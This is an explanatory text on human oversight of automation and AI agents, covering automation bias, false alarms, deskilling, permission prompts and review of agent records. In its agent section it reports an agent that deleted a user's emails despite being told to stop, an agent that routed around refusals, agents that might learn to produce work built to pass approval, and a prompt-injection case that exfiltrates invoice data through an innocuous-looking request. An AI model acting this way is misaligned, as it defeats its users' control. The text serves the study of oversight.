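Adaptive and adaptable automation pass whole tasks between the operator and the software. In decision support, the software gives advice and the operator makes every choice. This authority only helps if the operator can recognise bad advice, and people often follow advice that contradicts the evidence in front of them.

### Five forms of support

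Suppose the readings from one of the drone's motors start to drift, and the operator has to decide whether to continue the flight. The software could help her in five ways, listed roughly in order of how much of the decision the software makes.

| Form | What the software shows | What she has to do to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | A yellow frame around the reading for motor 3 | Read the number, and look at the readings without a frame |
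| Warning | "Motor 3 may be failing" | Find out whether the fault is real, from the vibration, current and wind |
| Ranking | "1. Land in the field. 2. Return. 3. Continue." | Check the assumptions behind the order, and whether an option is missing |
| Recommending | "Land in the field" | Think of the alternatives herself and compare them |
| Criticising | "Motor 3 may not last the 4 km back", after she chooses to return | Weigh one objection against her own reasons |

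Criticism comes last because it follows her choice, but it may be the easiest to check, since she has already thought the decision through. Its weakness is that if the software flags no problem, she may take that as approval when the software lacks the data to find one.

Designers also decide how forcefully a system presents its advice. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, rank displays by assertiveness, from showing data neutrally, through highlighting and recommending, to interrupting the user, blocking her work and taking over. On their scale, a warning that she must acknowledge before continuing is more assertive than a recommendation in the corner of the screen, although it leaves more of the decision to her. They advise using the least assertive display that is sufficient, because a misleading interruption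 can badly damage performance. They base this guidance on a literature review and feedback from practitioners, and say it still needs testing.

### Why most alarms are false

A warning looks like modest help, but it is hard to act on when faults are rare. Suppose the motor monitor raises an alarm on 95 per cent of flights with a hazardous fault and on 5 per cent of flights without one. With a fault in 1 flight in 200, 20,000 flights would produce:

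| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
| **Total** | **1,090** | **18,910** | **20,000** |

Only 95 of the 1,090 alarms, or 8.7 per cent, are real. At ten flights a day, the operator gets an alarm about every other working day, but a real one only about every 21 working days. The alarm is still informative, since the chance of a fault is 8.7 per cent once it sounds, up from 0.5 per cent beforehand. But if she grounds the drone after every alarm, about eleven out of twelve groundings will be unnecessary.

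The designer can make false alarms rarer by having the monitor require stronger evidence, but it will miss more faults. If the readings follow bell curves, this monitor has a d′ of 3.29. Raising its threshold until only 0.5 per cent of healthy flights set off an alarm would mean that about 43 per cent of alarms were real, but it would cut the share of faults detected from 95 to 76 per cent.

### How people respond to false alarms

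In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. If the drone operator answered a random 8.7 per cent of her alarms, she would respond to only 8 of every 100 faults, even though her monitor detects 95. In practice she would do better, because she can use other readings to decide which alarms to take seriously.

Frequent false alarms can also change what people do when the alarm is silent. In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms made people respond less to alarms and also trust the monitor less when it was silent, so they lost some of the benefit of not having to check.

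False alarms do less harm when people have good evidence of their own. In 2009, Wickens and others examined nearly 500 alerts about possible collisions at five American air traffic control centres. About 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but there was no sign that they ignored more true alerts or responded to them later. They could see the aircraft on their screens and had often acted before the alert. A drone operator is in a worse position if the alert is the only sign of a weak motor.

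A graded alarm reduces the problem by using both thresholds from the calculation above. Strong evidence triggers a red warning with a sound, and weaker evidence triggers a silent yellow caution.

| Signal | Number in 20,000 flights | Real faults | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red warning | 176 | 76 | 43% |
| Yellow caution | 914 | 19 | 2% |

The monitor still detects 95 faults in 100, but the operator can now stop her other work for a red warning and check the motor when she has time for a yellow one. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues found that such alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without adding to their load. The drawback is that she will probably respond late to the 19 faults that get only a yellow caution.

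### Status or recommendation

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking other evidence. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simplified flying task. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and some also had an aid that prompted them when an event needed a response. When the aid failed to prompt them about an event, its users responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong prompt that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it 65 per cent of the time.

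Three experiments tested whether wrong advice does less harm if the machine describes the situation and leaves the person to choose the response. William Crocoll and Bruce Coury (1990) used a simulated air-defence task in which an aid identified an aircraft, recommended a response, or did both. The versions were about equally helpful when they were right, but the identification-only version did the least harm when it was wrong.

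Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) studied ice on aircraft, where a wrong response can be fatal. If ice makes the wing stall, the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If it makes the tail stall, the pilot should do nearly the opposite: pull the nose up and retract the flaps. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had one that showed what to do. Accurate information from either display improved their handling of the ice. Inaccurate information made both groups perform worse than the pilots without an aid, and the harm to performance was greater with the display that showed what to do.

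Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match artillery units to targets with an aid that was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, wrong advice about what to choose reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. At 60 per cent, both reduced it.

These results support showing status rather than recommending an action when the aid may be wrong and the person has time to think. Choosing the response gives the person another chance to notice that something doesn't fit. But status displays can also mislead, since a pilot who believes a false report of ice on the wing will carry out the wrong procedure. The experiments were also small, and recommendations save time. Suppose that recommending an action instead of showing status raises accuracy by 5 percentage points when the advice is right and lowers it by 20 when it is wrong. Recommending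 is then more accurate on average only if the advice is right more than 80 per cent of the time.

### People and AI compared with either alone

If the software reads photographs better than the operator, the company may wonder whether she should check its answers at all. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The effects below are in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

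| People and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better, in decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better, in creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

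AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI. In one of the experiments, people classifying pictures of birds got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In the same experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

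Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. A rough calculation fits this. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, and people always knew whom to believe, the final answer would be wrong only when both were wrong. Accuracy would then be about 95 per cent for the birds and 88 per cent for the reviews. People working with the AI came close to that accuracy with the birds but fell far short of it with the reviews.

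The average loss may be slightly overstated, because the better of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by chance. The loss also varies over time, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

The pattern has nevertheless reappeared with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so the data may contain errors.

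In the update, results were also better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, but it suggests that the company might have the software find and enlarge every insulator while the operator judges the cracks.

Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of oversight. An operator who wrongly overrules the software ten times may cause ten unnecessary repeat flights. If she also catches one crack that would have brought down a live cable, she may be worth having even though she lowers average accuracy.

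### Doctors and wrong advice

The most recent evidence on automation bias among professionals comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, with a smaller drop among more experienced radiologists.

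Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

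About 70 per cent of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. AI advice in real use is also wrong less than half the time, but that could make each error more dangerous, since people check a reliable machine less.

Some apparent automation bias is coincidence, because a hard case can mislead both the doctor and the software. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. The software generated suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who couldn't see it still gave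 the same diagnosis 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with 55.8 per cent for doctors who could. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a large effect.

The aid still helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without. The cases were deliberately difficult, the unaided doctors could not look anything up, and one of the three authors is affiliated with the tool's maker, so the benefit in ordinary practice may well be smaller.

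Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76 per cent with access to a language model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided group. But oversight can work well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented claims in 6.5 per cent of a model's answers. They usually spotted these claims and made fewer errors overall when they worked with the model.

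### Whether an aid erodes skill

An operator who relies on an aid may get worse at working without it, and therefore less able to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI highlights suspicious spots on the screen, which is one of the mildest forms of support.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such an aid in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after.

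*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) sets out the study's limits. It was not a randomised comparison of doctors who had and hadn't used AI, so something else that changed over those months could explain the fall. The patients differed between the two periods, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly. However, the later group included more men, who have more adenomas. That should have raised the rate, which makes the fall harder to dismiss.

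A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
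| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the aid. Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design that could reconcile the two studies, which is that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once people work unaided again. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians never came to depend on an aid that didn't help them.

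The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent interval extends to a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations after the AI was gone, and they had gained a year or more of practice, which could hide a decline. The evidence gives a company reason to measure its operators' unaided performance from time to time, but not to predict that it will fall.

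### Explaining the advice

The most popular remedy for automation bias is to have the system provide explanations. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend two types. A *local* explanation gives the reasons for one piece of advice, for example that the software detected a dark line 4 centimetres long on the insulator. A *global* explanation describes how the system works and where it fails, for example that it often labels wet dirt as cracks.

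The evidence for explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, people improved more compared with working alone when the AI explained its answers, but other features of those experiments could have caused the difference.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for presenting a model's advice. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who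 saw a single diagnosis.

However, the diagnoses with reasoning were also right more often, in 80 per cent of cases compared with 75 per cent for the single diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the reasoning made no significant difference when the researchers kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong.

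When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time if they saw its reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent of the time if they saw a single diagnosis. These figures don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians find errors. With the ranked list, radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong first choice 63 to 80 per cent of the time. A list is supposed to keep the alternatives open, so this result is a reason not to assume that milder forms of support are always safer.

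*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that biased output sharply reduced the benefit to physicians, and that step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. One likely cause is that the same system produces both the mistake and the explanation, so software that mistakes a shadow for a crack will also describe it as a crack.

An explanation should help more when checking it is easier than doing the task again. In a study using mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance if they made the AI's answer much easier to verify. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships and recommends, among other displays, ones that trace a manoeuvre to the collision regulation behind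 it. An officer who reads "Give way: vessel crossing from starboard" can confirm it with one look at the chart.

They also propose a system that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. This could spare a busy officer a long explanation, but the system depends on the same uncertain estimates as adaptive automation. The system could withhold an explanation just when the advice is wrong.

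Another remedy is to get a second opinion on the advice. In a trial reported by *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light may also work less well in practice, because other models can probably spot a researcher's deliberate error more easily than one they would make themselves.

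### Answering before seeing the advice

The designer can also ask the operator to commit to an answer before the software shows its own. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this alongside two similar measures, making people wait for the advice and making them ask for it. Taken together, the three measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. However, people liked them less, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

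Committing first can also make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

The method is useful mainly because it produces two separate answers. Suppose the operator finds 80 per cent of cracks unaided, the software finds 90 per cent, and their misses are independent. Of 100 cracks, both miss only 2, and they disagree about 26. The company needs a rule for these disagreements. For cracks, the sensible rule is to make a second pass whenever either the operator or the software reports one. Always deferring to the person is a poor rule, as the Austin school bus case showed.

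Reading every photograph before seeing the software's answer would take the operator as long as working without the software. The company could require this first reading only for towers beside roads and for a small random sample of the rest. The sample would keep her in practice and show how often she and the software each miss a crack that the other finds.

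## Overseeing AI software agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, files or email, whereas decision support leaves every action to the person. Suppose the inspection company uses an agent for its office work. The agent turns the day's photographs into a report, emails it to the network's owner and orders replacement insulators. It might take 200 actions in an hour. Most are trivial, such as opening a file, but a few spend money or reach people outside the company.

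People control such agents in four main ways, which they often combine.

| Arrangement | When the agent is about to order insulators | Closest design among those already described |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | It waits until the operator clicks "allow" | Level 5 of the ten levels, where the computer acts if the person approves |
| Setting standing rules in advance | It follows her rule for spending, which is "allow", "ask" or "never" | A one-off hand-over, unless the rule is "ask" |
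| Letting a model screen actions | A second AI model allows the order or refers it to her | Remote assistance, where software decides when to involve a person |
| Watching and interrupting | It places the order unless she stops it first | Supervisory control |

The first three need something outside the agent that can block an action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text, which the agent could fail to follow. A permission system between the agent and the mailbox would have blocked the deletions until she approved them.

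### Approving each action

An agent makes so many requests that approving every action takes much of the operator's time, although this looks like the safest arrangement because nothing happens without a person's consent. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each. At that pace, the operator would need 26 minutes to approve an hour of the agent's office work, time she could use to do some of it herself.

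People cope with permission requests by paying less attention to what they approve, which is called **approval fatigue**. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them, and 21 per cent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring once the requests looked familiar, and another approved without much thought when rushing to finish.

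Salerno and colleagues also cite Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems, since careful users would approve just as many if 93 per cent of the requests were harmless. The practitioners' accounts are better evidence, and they probably understate the problem, because few people like to admit that they don't read what they approve.

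Fatigue affects the review of some requests more than others. In the survey, 77 per cent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they do so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but it fails when a harmful action looks routine.

Refusing a request can also cause problems, because an agent may look for another way to finish the task. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. If the operator refuses to let the agent order insulators from one supplier, it may try another, even though she meant that it shouldn't order any. Salerno and colleagues therefore want permission prompts to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling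 out a whole approach.

### From approving to interrupting

Many users eventually stop approving each action. According to figures Anthropic published in February 2026, reported by The Decoder, new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

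The figures on interruptions don't establish that experienced users catch more errors. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who has switched on automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. Suppose an agent attempts 10 bad actions in every 100 turns. A new user refuses 7 of them and interrupts 5 times for other reasons, such as changing her mind about the task. A year later she approves everything automatically and interrupts 9 times, 4 of them to stop a bad action, so she interrupts more often but stops fewer bad actions.

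CFA UK, which reposted the main findings, quotes Anthropic's view that experienced users tend to change their method of oversight, from reviewing each action to intervening only when needed. Researchers would have to know how many errors the agents made, including those that nobody noticed, to tell whether users intervene every time it is needed.

The comparison between new and experienced users has two other weaknesses. According to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, Claude Code requires approval for each action by default, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

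Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it does so more than twice as often as people interrupt it. These pauses help when the agent recognises that an instruction is ambiguous, but an agent that misunderstands an instruction without any sign of doubt won't stop to ask, just as a drone whose software classifies a weak motor as normal won't call its operator.

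A missed error matters more when no one can undo it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that most actions in Anthropic's data were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as sending a message to someone outside. An operator who checks every ten minutes can still correct a badly written report but can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

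### Rules that postpone the decision

Standing rules seem to avoid both fatigue and the need to watch the agent. For example, the operator decides once that the agent may never delete photographs, and the permission system applies that rule every time. Yan tested whether people use standing rules this way.

The 113 participants were Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, an airport trip and tidying up in the evening. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests, such as booking the ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those requests. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

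One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model had decided beforehand which actions to allow and which to refer to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

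| | Approving each action | Screening by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.1 to 32.1. They also blocked 14.5 points less than screening by a model, though that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. They didn't reliably save time, but they might over a longer period because people set the rules only once.

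Most of the 140 rules that participants wrote left the decision for later: 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". The 35 people in this group faced a total of 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of those actions.

People had a reason to choose "ask" for spending, since "never" would have stopped the airport ride and "allow" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. But that can't fully explain the choice, because 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything legitimate, though participants couldn't know this when they wrote the rule. When the requests came, 15 of the 23 let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private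 messages.

It is harder to explain why people with standing rules approved so much more when asked. The fact that they saw only the requests their own rules had sent back can't account for it, even though someone who chose "ask" may be more permissive than someone who chose "never". Counting every overreach action, including those that "never" rules blocked, 60 per cent went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40 per cent when people approved each action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. The experiment can't test that, and participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

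The word "overreach" may also make the result sound worse than it is. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome, and all 31 people asked about it under standing rules approved it. The difference remains when that call is excluded. People approved 61 per cent of the other overreach prompts under standing rules, 40 per cent with screening and 32 per cent when approving each action.

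Two limits matter more. The study took about 11 minutes on average, including questionnaires, and nobody's money or messages were at stake, so people might refuse more in real life, or refuse less after a month of prompts. Allocation to groups was also only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group alone. The original random sample had only 16 people in that group, but the gap between them and the people who approved each action was 25.0 points, so the extra recruitment doesn't seem to have produced the result.

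Yan's participants had only four broad categories, and a narrower rule would settle more decisions. For example, the inspection company could let its agent spend up to $200 with its usual supplier and forbid all other purchases. Yan also suggests showing people, before they choose "ask", how many requests the rule would send back to them. Another suggestion is to run reversible actions after a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The countdown is level 6 on the ten-level scale, and it relies on the user being there to see it.

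Software that enforces a rule also has to recognise the actions the rule covers. In a separate test, Yan had an AI model sort tools into categories from their names and descriptions. A "never" rule based on this sorting would have missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked, even though nobody had tried to disguise them.

### Letting a model screen the actions

When a model screens actions, the operator sees only the ones that look doubtful. In Yan's experiment, the model screened well, referring all seven overreach actions to participants but only three of the eleven necessary ones. Participants then approved nearly half of the overreach. A better screening model could have reduced these approvals only by blocking the actions itself.

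Screening is harder when the work doesn't follow a script. Yan cites another test, with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that they should have stopped. The programmer Simon Willison distinguishes accidental damage by an agent from *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. He prefers screening by a model to constant human approval, because people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't stay careful, but prompt injection worries him more than accidents. Unlike an agent that deletes something by accident, an attacker can try to make the harmful action look like part of the job.

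### Showing what an action would do

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless because the harm lies in earlier steps. Suppose a user tells an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a user who is shown only this step has no reason to refuse.

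The researchers designed a prompt that connects the steps. It repeats the user's original restriction and shows exactly which file would go to whom, along with the combined effect of the steps. Here, a file built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. Each statement links to the recorded events behind it. The information comes from software that tracks the source of every file's contents, never from the agent's own account.

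Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of all steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
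| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The fairest way to test the new design is to compare it with the log, which contained the same facts in time order. After adjustment, the share of harmful requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new design than with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The design may well help, but 20 people per prompt were too few to establish that. Where the harm depended on a chain of several files, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the new design and the same number with the log.

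Better prompts also take people twice as long to answer as a short description, so showing one for every action would add to approval fatigue. Half the requests in the study were harmful. Someone who sees one harmful request a month would probably catch a smaller share of them, as people do when they search for rare targets.

The tracking software helped more when no people were involved. In a test without participants, it detected 89 per cent of violations. When the researchers let it block actions automatically, the share of test runs with one agent that ended in a harmful effect fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, with slight disruption to legitimate work. The test with people used a different measure, so the 5 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 24 per cent that people approved. But if software can already establish that an action breaks the user's own restriction, there is little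 reason to ask a tired person whether to allow it.

### Reading the record afterwards

People who let an agent run often check the result when it has finished, as 52 per cent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents do. The agent's record of its work can be long, and 42 per cent of respondents sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it partway through because of time, fatigue or the amount of information.

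In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make such records easier to check. They worked with Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. It displays its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots, and the user can take over the browser at any time.

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. The hardest task was to find out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. Some errors were small and easy to miss. In another task, the agent logged that there were three items in a shopping basket that held two, and the participant believed the log.

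A second study, also with 12 people, compared three ways to summarise the record. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of what the task required. When they accepted a wrong answer, it was often because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, but a sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

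The researchers then built an interface around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome with the new interface | Effect (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy of the final judgement | +0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when the person had missed an error | +0.85 |

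People found errors faster, but their final judgements were hardly more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The study was small, so it could have missed a useful gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is still a warning against judging an interface by asking users whether they like it. An operator who feels sure about a wrong report is less likely to check it again before it goes to the customer.

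All these designs help a person check what the record contains. Choices that the agent made but never mentioned are harder to check. For example, the agent might leave blurred photographs out of the report, so that a tower with no usable pictures appears to have no cracks. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could find such choices and direct the user to them.

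Their benchmark has three parts, each with 100 software projects or sessions. In one, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's documentation, and the model had to find behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer specified. In another, they changed the code's behaviour in ways that the existing tests didn't detect. The last part used real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The model saw only what had happened before the objection and had to identify the choice the user objected to.

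On the real sessions, eight models working from the raw record pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of cases. The researchers also wrote software that groups the record into linked activities before the model reads it, which raised the range to 37 to 61 per cent. For three of the models, the average from the raw record fell from 67 per cent in the shortest sessions to 42 per cent in the longest, where a person most needs the help.

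Even the best model missed the evidence in about four sessions out of ten. The benchmark didn't test people. An operator who knows what she wants might spot choices that a model overlooks, but she might also read the model's list, find nothing worrying and stop looking, which is a form of automation bias.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at overseeing agents the longer they do it. Their argument extends Bainbridge's, roughly as follows:

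1. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, so people rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes.
2. The agent has taken over the work that kept people skilled and informed.
3. People therefore become less able to judge its actions, and they approve more without real scrutiny.
4. If developers train agents on these approvals, the agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve, with confident summaries and simplified plans, which makes scrutiny harder still.

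There is good evidence for the first step, including from the practitioners who skim requests. The evidence for the next two is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other uses of AI, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing essays is very different from supervising an agent, and the colonoscopy studies disagreed about whether doctors lose skill. Salerno and colleagues cite a more relevant study, in which students who used coding agents completed more of their tasks at first but understood the code less. This suggests that people may never build the understanding they need, but it isn't evidence that experts lose theirs.

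The fourth step is new compared with Bainbridge, who wrote about machines that didn't learn from their operators. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility rather than an observation. It is plausible because an approval is ambiguous. If an operator clicks "allow" 200 times in an afternoon, a developer can't tell whether the operator agreed or was tired. Salerno and colleagues make the same point about permission systems that learn from past decisions, and advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

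The first of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The difference between pages and actions is real, but Anthropic's figures show that people do change how they supervise agents. Nobody has measured whether the new habits catch more or fewer errors.

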